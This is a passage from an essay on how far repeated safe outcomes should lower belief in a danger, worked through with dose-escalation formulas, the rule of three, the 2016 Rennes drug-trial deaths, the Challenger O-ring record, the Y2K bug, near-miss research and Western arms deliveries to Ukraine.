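Satya Benson asked when someone who wrongly believes that a harm is inevitable should give up the belief. The formula gives an answer if the believer is less than certain. Danger and harmlessness become equally likely when the survival probability S(x) falls to (1 − q)/q. For a doctor who starts 80% sure of the danger (q = 0.8), that is 25%. For someone who starts 95% sure it is about 5%, and at 99% it is about 1%.

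In the earlier example of the 1,000 days, most of the drop in confidence comes near the end. The person who began 99% sure should still be 98% sure after 500 quiet days and 91% sure after 900. Their confidence should then fall to about 50% after 990 days and 9% after 999. So they are right to remain confident through the first 900 days, but wrong if they are still confident on the last day.

The dose at which the doctor switches from expecting danger to expecting harmlessness depends on the shape of the prior. The four priors compared earlier all had a median of 500 mg, so they all leave the doctor 67% sure of the danger after 500 mg proves safe. But danger and harmlessness become equally likely at 750 mg under the uniform prior, 1,000 mg under the exponential, 1,581 mg under the log-scale prior and 5,000 mg under the power law. A doctor who chooses the shape only after seeing the safe doses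 can always pick one that puts the switch at a slightly higher dose.

Two people may also need very different amounts of evidence because they start from different priors. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) has an example from physics. A model predicts an average of three events in an experiment. The chance of seeing no events is 5% if the model is true and 100% if it is false. The experiment finds none. The probability that the model is true still depends on the prior. A physicist who was 99% sure of the model should now be about 83% sure, and one who was 50% sure should now be about 5% sure. The same result reduces both physicists' odds by a factor of 20.

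*Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, a paper on searches for bursts of gravitational waves, describes physicists as tending to believe that such bursts could exist until experiments have ruled out even the lowest conceivable rate. The bursts do remain possible until then, but their existence becomes less likely each time an experiment excludes a rate that looked plausible. Someone who warns of a danger and considers it just as likely until every possible threshold has been ruled out is making the same mistake as the students who kept the desk at 80%.

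Fidel Castro's age is an extreme case because the evidence that men are mortal is so strong. Suppose we give him one chance in a billion of being immortal and, if he is mortal, one chance in a million of reaching 110. If he reaches 110, the probability that he is immortal rises to only about one in a thousand. If he appeared to reach 150, a mistaken or forged birth record would be a much better explanation than immortality. The doctor should reason the same way about a patient who survives 5,000 mg. The formula then puts the danger at zero, but only because the doctor assumed that no threshold could lie above 5,000 mg. If that range was quite likely too narrow, the patient's survival mainly shows that the doctor set the limit too low.

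### Whether Alexander assumes the threshold

The complaint that Alexander assumes the point in dispute amounts to saying that he sets q to 1 in the formula. No evidence, including any number of safe outcomes, can then lower the posterior below 1.

Falk and colleagues find this reasoning in a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. As others are smashed and turn out to be empty, he becomes surer of the next, until he breaks the last one and finds the pearl. They cite a 1966 reply in *New Scientist* by D. E. H. Jones, who wrote that a scientist would start by giving Holmes's theory perhaps a 50% chance of being right, and would see every empty bust as evidence that there was no pearl. On those odds, five empty busts would leave a 1/7 chance that the sixth contained it.

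Whether Holmes's certainty is a fault depends on where it came from. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that nothing short of discovering the Fountain of Youth should move us away from the actuarial table for Castro. His confidence is justified because billions of other people have died, but he has no comparable record of how Putin responds to deliveries of conventional weapons.

His case about AI falls somewhere in between. He says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. That supports putting q close to 1 for everything people might build over several centuries, but it is a much weaker reason to do so for the next few increases in computing power, which were the subject of the California bill he was discussing.

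But Alexander's advice depends on weaker assumptions than his critics think. The table below gives the doctor's figures for four values of q, using the same log-scale prior.

| Initial belief in the danger | Belief after 500 mg is safe | Risk of the first dose, 100 mg | Risk from 500 to 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 15.1% | 30.1% |
| 80% | 67% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
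| 20% | 11% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

A doctor who gives no better than even odds that the drug has a lethal dose in the range should still put the risk of the fourth dose at 10%, which is higher than the risk of the first. Few patients would accept a one in ten chance of death for the sake of an experiment. The objection therefore refutes the claim that safe outcomes are no evidence against the danger, and it weakens the warning considerably when q is low, but it does not show that the fourth dose is safe after three safe ones.

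### Two rules for reading a safe outcome

*Absence of Evidence* defines evidence for a hypothesis as an observation that is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. So an outcome that is equally likely under both hypotheses is not evidence for either. If the patient takes 40 mg and lives, the doctor should not become less worried, because the lowest threshold in the doctor's range is 50 mg and survival was certain either way.

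Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, give an example that uses time instead of dose. They treat each of the 56 years in which nobody had built a machine with general intelligence as the toss of a coin of unknown bias. If the chance of success had been 10% a year, the probability of 56 years without success would have been only 0.3%, so the record counts heavily against that estimate. But it is little help in choosing between an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million, because the probability of 56 years without success is about 76% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

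The other rule concerns outcomes that do favour one side. If harm would raise a person's belief in the danger, safety must lower it, if only slightly. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this principle its informal name and notes that mathematicians call it the law of total expectation. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior. Otherwise people could predict which way their beliefs would move, and should already have moved them.

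The patient's first dose is an example of this rule. There is a 12% chance that the patient dies, which would raise the doctor's belief in the danger from 80% to 100%. There is an 88% chance that the patient lives, which would lower it by a little under 3 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out. Alexander is right that the safe dose was not a failed prediction, but the doctor still has to become slightly less confident in the danger.

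The imbalance also explains why one death can matter more than many survivals. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) compares how a single failure affects the claim that something always succeeds with how it affects expectations about the next case. Suppose somebody who starts with no idea of a drug's success rate watches 100 patients take the same dose. If all 100 survive, the chance that the next patient will survive is 101/102, or about 99%. If one dies, the chance is 100/102, or about 98%. The death hardly changes the outlook for the next patient, but it refutes the claim that the dose is always harmless.

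In 1942, during the debate over interning Japanese Americans, a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out that there had been no sabotage. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He argued that the saboteurs were waiting for a date they had already set, according to the testimony reproduced in Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren*. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses the episode to argue the opposite. A secret network might well stay quiet, but quiet is even more likely if there is no network, so the lack of sabotage should have made Warren less worried that one existed.

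Several commenters on that essay defended him by distinguishing disorganised saboteurs, who would probably have acted by then, from a disciplined network that was holding back. Their argument has some merit. Suppose an official saw a 50% chance of no saboteurs, a 30% chance of disorganised ones and a 20% chance of a disciplined network, and put the chances of a quiet winter in those cases at 100%, 40% and 95%. After a quiet winter, the chance of a disciplined network rises from 20% to 23%, although the chance of any saboteurs at all falls from 50% to 38%. If a coordinated attack would do ten times as much damage as scattered sabotage, the expected damage rises by about 8%.

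But the official would then have to accept that an act of sabotage would have been strong evidence that the saboteurs were disorganised, and would have cut the expected damage by more than a third. Warren could have defended his inference this way only if the bombing of a railway bridge would have reassured him, and nothing in his testimony suggests that it would have.

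## How far safe results at one level reach

In the drug example so far, a dose above the patient's threshold always killed and a dose below it never did, so repeating a safe dose taught the doctor nothing. But people differ in how much of a drug they can tolerate, and a worn seal may hold on nine launches and leak on the tenth. In such cases each level carries a risk between 0 and 100%. A single safe outcome doesn't rule out a high risk, but each further one makes a high risk less plausible, so repeating the step becomes worthwhile.

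### The rule of three

Suppose a dose harms each person who takes it with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that n people all take it safely is (1 − p)^n. If the dose harms one person in ten, there is a 53% chance that a trial of six people will produce no injuries and so miss the danger.

To find how large a risk n safe results leave open, statisticians look for the value of p that would have made such a clean record only 5% likely:

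(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| People who took the dose safely | Exact upper bound on the risk | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 24 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 84 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
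| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shortcut works well for more than about 30 people. For six volunteers it is too rough, and the exact formula gives 39%.

If the risk were higher than 39%, six volunteers would all stay well less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the risk is 95% likely to be below 39%, because that probability also depends on how likely each level of risk seemed beforehand. A doctor who began by treating every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after seeing all six stay well, be 95% sure that the risk was below 35%, and would put the seventh volunteer's risk at 1 in 8.

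"No harmful effect observed" therefore means little without a sample size. That result leaves open a risk almost 400 times as large when six people were tested as when 3,000 were. A trial needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one person in a hundred.

### Carrying the bound to a higher level

If the risk never falls as the dose rises, a bound found at 20 mg also holds at 10 mg, but it may not hold at 50 mg. Extending the bound to 50 mg requires assuming a dose-response curve, which gives the share of people harmed at each dose.

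Suppose 300 people have taken 20 mg safely, so the upper bound on the risk at that dose is 1%. The table shows how large the risk at 50 mg could be under four assumptions.

| Assumption about the risk | Upper bound at 50 mg |
|---|---|
| It is proportional to the dose | 2.5% |
| It grows with the square of the dose | 6% |
| It grows with the fourth power of the dose | 39% |
| Everybody's threshold lies between 20 and 50 mg | 100% |

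We can't tell from the 300 safe results which assumption is right. Testing 3,000 people at 20 mg would divide the first three figures by ten and leave the last at 100%. Only results from higher doses, or knowledge of how the drug works, could rule out the last assumption.

### The drug trial in Rennes

In July 2015 a contractor called Biotrial began testing BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, on volunteers in Rennes. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it might relieve pain.

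After the accident, the French medicines regulator, ANSM, published *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016), which lists every dose. Forty-eight people took the drug once, six at each of eight doses from 0.25 to 100 mg. Another 12 took 40 mg twice, nearly three weeks apart, to test the effect of food. A further 24 took it every day for ten days, six each at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg. That makes 84 people, not counting those on placebo, and the regulator received no reports of serious harm to any of them.

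On 6 January 2016 six more people started on 50 mg a day. On the fifth day one of them developed blurred vision and a severe headache, and he went to hospital that evening. The other five received their sixth dose the next morning. The man in hospital fell into a coma and died on 17 January. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and colleagues, reports that four of the others developed neurological symptoms and the fifth went to hospital as a precaution. Nearly a year later a Bial official said that the injured survivors still had memory loss, headaches and tremors, according to CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial*.

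All 84 volunteers were unharmed, which would put the upper bound on the risk at 3.5% if they had all taken the same course. But only six had taken 20 mg a day for ten days, so even at that dose the risk could still have been as high as 39%. Nobody had taken more than 20 mg on consecutive days.

An expert committee that ANSM set up called the last steps "too abrupt". The daily dose had doubled at each step up to 20 mg and then increased 2.5-fold, when common sense would suggest smaller steps towards the end. The committee also saw little reason to go as high as 100 mg, because the drug blocked FAAH almost completely at 5 mg.

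Bial replied that none of the earlier groups had shown any warning signs and that the combined results had shown nothing unexpected. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* partly supports the company, describing a possible threshold effect that nobody anticipated from the data available at the time. The committee itself accepted that nobody could have foreseen the problem when the trial began, but it thought Bial should have revised its plan once results from the volunteers came in.

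Bial's defence shows only that nobody had grounds to predict injuries at 50 mg. The company needed grounds to expect that dose to be safe, and six unharmed volunteers at 20 mg were not enough evidence of that. If earlier results couldn't show which doses were dangerous, that was a reason to raise the dose in smaller steps.

There may well have been warnings, too. Bird and colleagues report that two of the six volunteers on 10 mg a day each had double or blurred vision twice, which the trial's safety committee judged unrelated to the drug. CenterWatch mentions headaches lasting 29 and 47 hours among volunteers on 10 or 20 mg. But no visual problems appeared at 20 mg. If the drug disturbed the vision of a third of those who took it, all six people in a group would avoid visual problems about 9% of the time, so the lack of problems at 20 mg is weak evidence in Bial's favour.

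The timing of the blood tests is harder to defend. Bird and colleagues report that, from the 10 mg group onwards, the trial team chose each daily dose using drug measurements from two groups earlier. When they settled on 50 mg, the latest measurements they used came from people on 10 mg. The new dose was therefore five times the one those measurements covered, and they were the most important evidence for a drug that might build up in the body. European regulators later revised their guideline for first trials in humans, and the new version took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

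### Which quantity to watch

Whether 50 mg a day was a new level at all depends on what one measures.

| Quantity | Highest level taken safely before | Level in the 50 mg group |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a single dose | 100 mg | 50 mg |
| Daily dose over ten days | 20 mg | 50 mg |
| Total amount taken | 200 mg | 250 mg when the first man fell ill, 500 mg planned |

By the first measure, the volunteers were taking half the dose that six people had already taken safely, but by the others they were going well beyond anything tested. The group on 50 mg passed the earlier maximum total of 200 mg on the fifth day, when the first man fell ill. The others received 300 mg each. All the results are therefore consistent with a threshold for the total amount above 200 mg, although there were too few people to establish one.

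If the total dose is what mattered, smaller steps would have protected the volunteers less than the committee's criticism suggests. A group on 30 mg a day would have reached 270 mg on the ninth day. Starting the volunteers several days apart would have helped more, because the first illness would have come before the others had taken as much.

The total is still a crude measure, since the body removes some of the drug between doses. Suppose half of what is in the body disappears each day, which is a half-life of one day. Somebody on 50 mg a day has 50 mg in the body after the first dose, 75 mg after the second and 87.5 mg after the third. The amount approaches 100 mg and never exceeds it. In general, for a daily dose D and a half-life of h days, the amount just after a dose levels off at:

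D / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

With a half-life of two days, the amount in the body from 50 mg a day passes 100 mg on the third day and levels off at about 171 mg. Bird and colleagues therefore consider that 50 mg a day would be hard to justify unless the half-life was known to be a day at most, because only then would the volunteers stay within the range covered by the single doses. According to the expert committee, the half-life was long and grew longer at higher doses. At 20 mg a day the amount stays below 100 mg for any half-life up to about three days, so that course could easily be safe without showing much about 50 mg.

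Even the amount of the drug in the body may be the wrong quantity to track. The committee suspected that the drug gradually built up in the brain and bound to targets other than the enzyme FAAH. The share of FAAH blocked, which was the obvious thing to monitor, had almost reached its maximum at 5 mg. It would have hardly changed between 5 mg and 50 mg, while the amount of the drug available to bind to other targets grew tenfold.

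### The Challenger launch

Attention to the wrong quantity also contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. Even if conditions never change, 24 safe flights leave open a risk of up to 12% per flight. The conditions for this launch were new, since the forecast was 31°F and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

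The danger lay in the boosters, whose segments met at six "field joints" sealed by rubber O-rings. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley describe the ensuing discussion in the introduction to their 1989 paper *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*. The participants looked at a plot of the earlier flights with O-ring damage. The points formed a U, with heavy damage at both 53°F and 75°F, and the group concluded that the record showed no evidence of a temperature effect.

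But the plot left out the flights without damage. Simonoff (1999) lists 23 earlier launches. All four at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made the same comparison and concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F. If temperature had made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the seven launches with damage included all four of the coldest. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern is still striking. The 16 safe launches, which the managers had discarded as uninformative, were the best evidence that cold was dangerous.

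They were also reassured by measurements of how far hot gas had eroded the O-rings. The worst erosion on a booster's field joint was 0.053 inches, and in tests a ring still sealed after engineers had cut away 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, described this as a margin of about two and a half. But the engineers were worried that a cold ring would seal too late, which the erosion margin did not address. A booster's joints open slightly at ignition, and a cold, stiff ring is slow to follow the metal. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact, one at 75°F lost it for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes.

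There had also been reason to doubt the depth calculations. In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. The calculations had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did.

Estimating the danger at 31°F meant going 22 degrees below the coldest launch, when all the earlier launches together spanned only 28 degrees. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fits an S-shaped curve to the flight record. With the leak-test pressure used on Challenger, the probability p that hot gas erodes the main O-ring in a given field joint at t degrees is:

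ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

This gives about 1% at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The 90% interval at 31°F is wide, from 50% to 100%, which the document attributes to the extrapolation. Even that range depends on the curve keeping its shape below 53°F.

The document's own data include ground firings at 40, 45 and 49°F that caused no recorded O-ring damage, although the curve implies erosion in between half and four fifths of field joints at those temperatures. Either the curve is too steep, or a motor on a test stand is a poor substitute for one in flight. Someone who wanted to launch could have cited these firings as safe outcomes well below 53°F, but would have had to argue that ground firings and flights were alike.

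Erosion was also only the first step towards disaster. Based on past flights, the estimated chance was 29% that hot gas would get past an eroded main ring, and 29% that it would then erode the backup ring. Nobody could say how often an eroded backup ring would fail, because none had. If it failed a quarter of the time, the 90% interval for the probability of losing a joint on the flight would be 1% to 12%. If it always failed, the interval would be about 4% to 40%.

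Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates the probability of a milder event, damage to at least one main O-ring. With a flat prior, that probability at 31°F is 99%, with an interval of 89% to 100%. A prior built on an engineering judgement of 80% at that temperature lowers it to 87% and widens the interval to between 62% and 99%. The choice of prior matters this much because no launch in the data was near 31°F. But damage was very likely under either prior, and the bench tests gave a physical reason to believe it.

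None of these calculations was available on the night. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he was asked to quantify his concerns and could not. He felt that NASA was asking the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved this. Five of the six field joints held on the day of the launch, so a prediction that all six would fail would have been wrong.

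The engineers had warned that this step might cause harm, and a 13% risk is enough to justify that warning. At that risk, the launch could also easily have succeeded. NASA would then have had a safe flight at 31°F, and the engineers would have had a false alarm on their record.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When conditions stay the same, a safe record can support firmer claims. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) considers undersea robots, which might puncture a pipeline by mistake. Each time a robot enters an unsafe state, the chance of such a catastrophe may be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To show with the rule of three that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 safe trials. Counting failures wouldn't help either, because engineers would redesign the robot after a catastrophe,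 and the old data would no longer apply.

When no trial has failed, dividing failures by trials gives an estimated risk of zero, which is plainly too optimistic. An engineer could instead choose a full prior for the risk, but Zhao and colleagues object that without failures there is too little data to correct a bad choice. They use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bishop, Strigini and others developed for safety-critical software. The engineer states only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculates the risk under the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

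In a simple version, the engineer states only q, the probability that the system has a dangerous fault at all. If there is a fault, it causes harm on each run with some unknown probability x. The chance of n safe runs is then (1 − x)^n, which takes the place of the survival probability in the formula for the doctor's belief in the danger. After n safe runs, the chance of harm during the next m is:

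q(1 − x)^n (1 − (1 − x)^m) / (q(1 − x)^n + 1 − q)

The engineer now looks for the x that makes this as large as possible. A fault with a very large x would almost certainly have shown itself already, and one with a very small x would hardly matter over the next m runs, so the worst case lies in between. If q is 50% and the future stretch is as long as the safe one, the worst case is a fault that had a 41% chance of staying hidden so far, which gives a 17% chance of harm. Spreading the belief over several values of x can't raise this maximum.

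| Initial belief that there is a fault (q) | Harm in a stretch one tenth as long | Harm in a stretch of equal length | Harm in a stretch ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 17% | 40% |
| 80% | 7% | 38% | 72% |

After one safe year, an engineer who started at even odds that a system had a fault can claim at least an 83% chance of another safe year, without any opinion about how often a fault would strike. The engineer could make a much stronger claim about the next five weeks, but only a weak one about the next decade. Someone who began certain that there was a fault, and didn't know how often it would strike, could claim nothing.

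The engineer has to defend the starting belief on other grounds, such as the quality of the design. Shuttle managers would have struggled to defend theirs, because O-ring damage on seven flights was direct evidence of a fault. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that x stays the same. It applies to further flights at 53 to 81°F, or further people taking 20 mg a day, but not to a launch at 31°F or a course at 50 mg.

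To extend the claim to a higher level, the engineer needs a limit on how much riskier each run could become. If each run at the new level is at most ten times as risky, and the risk per run is small, a future stretch of equal length is at most about as risky as one ten times as long at the old level. For someone who started at even odds, the worst-case chance of harm then rises from 17% to 40%. The factor of ten has to come from something such as the half-life of the drug or the stiffness of cold rubber, because no number of safe runs at the old level can establish it.

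## Why a safe outcome may be weak evidence

A safe outcome means only that nobody has observed harm, which can happen even when the danger is real. An engineer who counts safe runs therefore assumes that a harmful run would have looked different. The more likely a safe outcome is when the danger is real, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1 and the weaker the evidence.

### Harm that takes time to appear

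Suppose a factory worker has breathed in a new kind of dust. A doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the dust has started a lung disease, which would cause no symptoms for years. Let d be the probability that the disease, if present, would have caused symptoms by now. The probability of having no symptoms is 1 − d if the worker has the disease and 1 if not, so the absence of symptoms multiplies the odds of disease by 1 − d.

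| Years since the exposure | Chance that the disease would have shown (d) | Factor (1 − d) | Probability of disease if the worker is still well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.98 | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 30 | 80% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 40 | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

Ten healthy years sound reassuring, but they hardly change the doctor's estimate, because only one case in ten shows that early.

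Observing a large group gives an answer sooner. Suppose 200 people breathed in the dust and that, if it is harmful, it eventually gives the disease to one person in ten. If so, each worker has a 1% chance of having fallen ill after ten years, and the chance that all 200 are still well is about 13%. If the doctor began with a 50% estimate that the dust was harmful, seeing no illness among the 200 should lower it to about 12%. Ten years is too short to learn much about any one worker.

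Delay matters most when people raise the level faster than the harm can become visible. In the drug example, a dose above the threshold killed at once. Suppose instead that it starts fatal damage, which has a 30% chance of becoming visible in each interval between doses. Of the doctor's 1,000 possible drugs, 500 have thresholds at or below 500 mg, and the damage from about 254 of those would still not be visible just before the fourth dose. The other 500 drugs would have done no damage yet. A patient who seems well after three doses therefore has a 34% chance of already being fatally harmed.

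In that situation, waiting is informative. If the patient takes nothing for two more intervals and stays well, the chance falls to 20%. A doctor could learn faster from a blood test that detects the damage early, because the test raises d. The value of waiting is also why staggered starts would have helped in Rennes, where the volunteers on 50 mg a day all seemed well for four days.

A claim that harm is only delayed also needs a timetable stated in advance. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that these programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) reports that the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of the failures during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of that year. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, and Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of such failures for 2000 was therefore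 zero.

The absence of critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against there being dozens to come, but weak evidence against one or two. If one critical failure was going to happen, there was a 65% chance that it would not happen in 1999. If there were seven, each with its own independent date, the chance that none would happen that year was only 5%.

After 1 January also passed quietly, Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* suggested, by Quiggin's account, that only 5% of the problems had emerged so far. Under Gartner's timetable, 45% should have emerged by then. For a single expected failure, this change raises the chance of having seen nothing yet, 1 − d, from 0.55 to 0.95, so the lack of failures becomes much weaker evidence of safety. New information about when failures occur could justify revising d, but the lack of failures alone can't.

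### Harm that people prevented

Someone who warns that computers will fail unless repaired makes no prediction about repaired computers. Suppose failure was certain without repairs and the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing it. A New Year without failures then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 (danger versus no danger), and someone who was 80% sure of the danger should still be 79% sure. The best evidence is what happened to people who heard the warning and did little about it.

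The millennium bug provides an unusual amount of such evidence. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion (The Conversation) to $500 billion (the top of Quiggin's range). The spending was very uneven. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and several Western governments made plans to evacuate their diplomats. In the United States, surveys found many of the 23 million small businesses unready. Yet Eastern Europe had no evident computer failures that night, and few small businesses reported trouble.

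If the warnings had been right and an unprepared country faced, say, a 70% chance of serious disruption, it would still have had a 30% chance of avoiding it. The chance of three such countries all avoiding it would have been less than 3% if their outcomes were independent, but they weren't, since countries bought much of the same software and shared information about it.

Defenders of the repairs say the comparison is unfair. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and had more practice coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that the standard account implied less advanced countries would have more trouble, because they relied on older machines and code.

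Others argued that the countries that did little had borrowed solutions from those that did a lot. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have borrowed them too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. This is a good objection to the spending, but it weakens the argument that the danger was small. If American repairs protected Italy, then Italy's safe outcome doesn't show what would have happened without repairs. Some of the help was direct. Motorola paid for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year.

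In surveys before the rollover, over 70% of American companies said they had already had glitches from the Y2K bug, although the public had heard about almost none of them. Computer Weekly describes failures at the New Year, including satellites that were out of action for hours, and says they would have been big news in any other week. So the bug was real, but staff could fix most of the faults after they happened.

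Quiggin published sceptical columns about the bug in 1998 and 1999, so he is judging a dispute in which he took part. Even so, the evidence from Italy and the small firms seems strong enough to refute the prediction that there would be a general collapse unless every system was repaired. It is much weaker evidence about heavily computerised banks or power companies, because nearly all of them made repairs. Quiggin would also have exempted a few critical systems from his policy of fixing things when they failed. Engineers could have tested those systems directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy. Organisations could have deliberately left some less important systems unrepaired and watched what happened.

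### Near misses

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) use "near miss" to mean a good outcome that depended on chance. They exclude disasters averted by a heroic last-minute effort.

Whether a near miss should raise the estimated risk depends on what people were unsure about beforehand. Suppose a machine has two barriers between normal operation and an accident. The first fails on 20% of runs if the machine is fragile and on 2% if it is sturdy. The second fails a quarter of the times it is needed, so the risk of an accident per run is 5% for a fragile machine and 0.5% for a sturdy one. An inspector initially considers the two equally likely and so estimates the risk at 2.75%. The machine then completes a run without an accident.

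| What the inspector learns about the run | Probability if fragile | Probability if sturdy | New belief that it is fragile | Estimated risk of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there was no accident | 95% | 99.5% | 49% | 2.7% |
| The first barrier held | 80% | 98% | 45% | 2.5% |
| The first barrier failed and the second held | 15% | 1.5% | 91% | 4.6% |

All three rows describe a safe outcome, but the next run looks almost twice as risky after the near miss as after a clean run. Recording the near miss only as "no accident" loses the most important information.

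A near miss can also lower the estimated risk. If the inspector already knows how often the first barrier fails and doubts only the second, each near miss is a successful test of the second. Challenger's managers reasoned this way when they treated eroded O-rings as proof of a safety margin, but their reasoning would have been sounder if they had known why the first seals were failing.

Psychologists have found that people tend to take the reassuring view even when the facts don't support it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, gave two groups the same data about failures. One group also read about earlier near misses and became more willing to take the risk. The near misses were not a good reason to be bolder, since both groups had the same failure data. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses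 than from obvious failures.

The researchers then studied natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of the risk. The studies covered floods and hurricanes, and included both professional risk experts and members of the public. According to Newswise, people in both groups who had experienced a near miss protected themselves less against the next hazard. The 2012 paper added scenarios about a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

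How a near miss is described greatly affects whether people prepare for the next threat. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that didn't happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. A householder who hears that a hurricane missed the town is less likely to prepare for the next one. If they hear that a tree fell a metre from the neighbour's bedroom, this effect weakens or reverses. Dillon thinks this is because the story changes how dangerous the event feels but barely changes people's estimate of its probability. If so, telling people the correct probability won't be enough to undo the effect.

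Evidence from real evacuations is more encouraging. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied what people did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and Dillon reports that they found no "cry wolf" effect. The unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions. This suggests that one false alarm need not make people ignore the next warning. It doesn't contradict the experiments, since residents facing a real storm can consult forecasts, officials and neighbours.

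### A threshold that moves

The truncation formula assumes that the threshold is fixed. A drug's lethal dose may be nearly fixed, but a government can become used to a provocation or lose patience with it. The dispute over Western weapons for Ukraine depends partly on whether Russia became used to them or lost patience.

Critics of caution say the fear of escalation was groundless because Russia tolerated each new weapon sent to Ukraine. Solodkyy (2024), in *The Failure of 'Escalation Management'*, written for a Ukrainian think tank, argues that Western fears about Russia deepened and prolonged the war. Alexander replied that nobody knows where the line is. The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* goes further, arguing that crossing a red line doesn't prove Russia was bluffing, because repeated provocations may build up pressure until Moscow acts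 to restore its credibility.

A third view is that the deliveries were safe partly because they came slowly, and that each one moved the threshold. Work by the political scientist Janice Stein offers some support for this. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein 2023) describes American policy as "learning by doing", with President Biden trying to avoid a war between NATO and Russia under radical uncertainty.

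The same record proves different things under these views. Suppose the West has raised its support in five steps of one unit each. If Russia's line is fixed, the record shows that the line is above five units and that sending all five at once would also have been safe. If Russia tolerates any small increase over what it is used to, the record shows only that it tolerates increases of one unit. In that case, the five safe steps are equally likely whether or not Russia would have tolerated a jump of five, so the likelihood ratio for that question is 1. If pressure accumulates, even repeating the last step could be dangerous, as it was for the volunteers who took the same dose every day.

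Reactions to similar steps at different times could help decide between the three. Growing reactions would suggest that pressure was building, and shrinking ones would suggest that Russia was getting used to the steps. The record is mixed. In November 2024, after the United States changed its policy on strikes inside Russia with ATACMS and the British Storm Shadow missile, Russia hit the city of Dnipro with a missile carrying multiple warheads. Baev (2024), in *Escalation Management*, considers the design more suitable for nuclear than conventional strikes, and *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)* describes the attack as partly a response to the new policy. Russia also widened the conditions for nuclear use in its official doctrine that month, but it did not carry out a nuclear strike.

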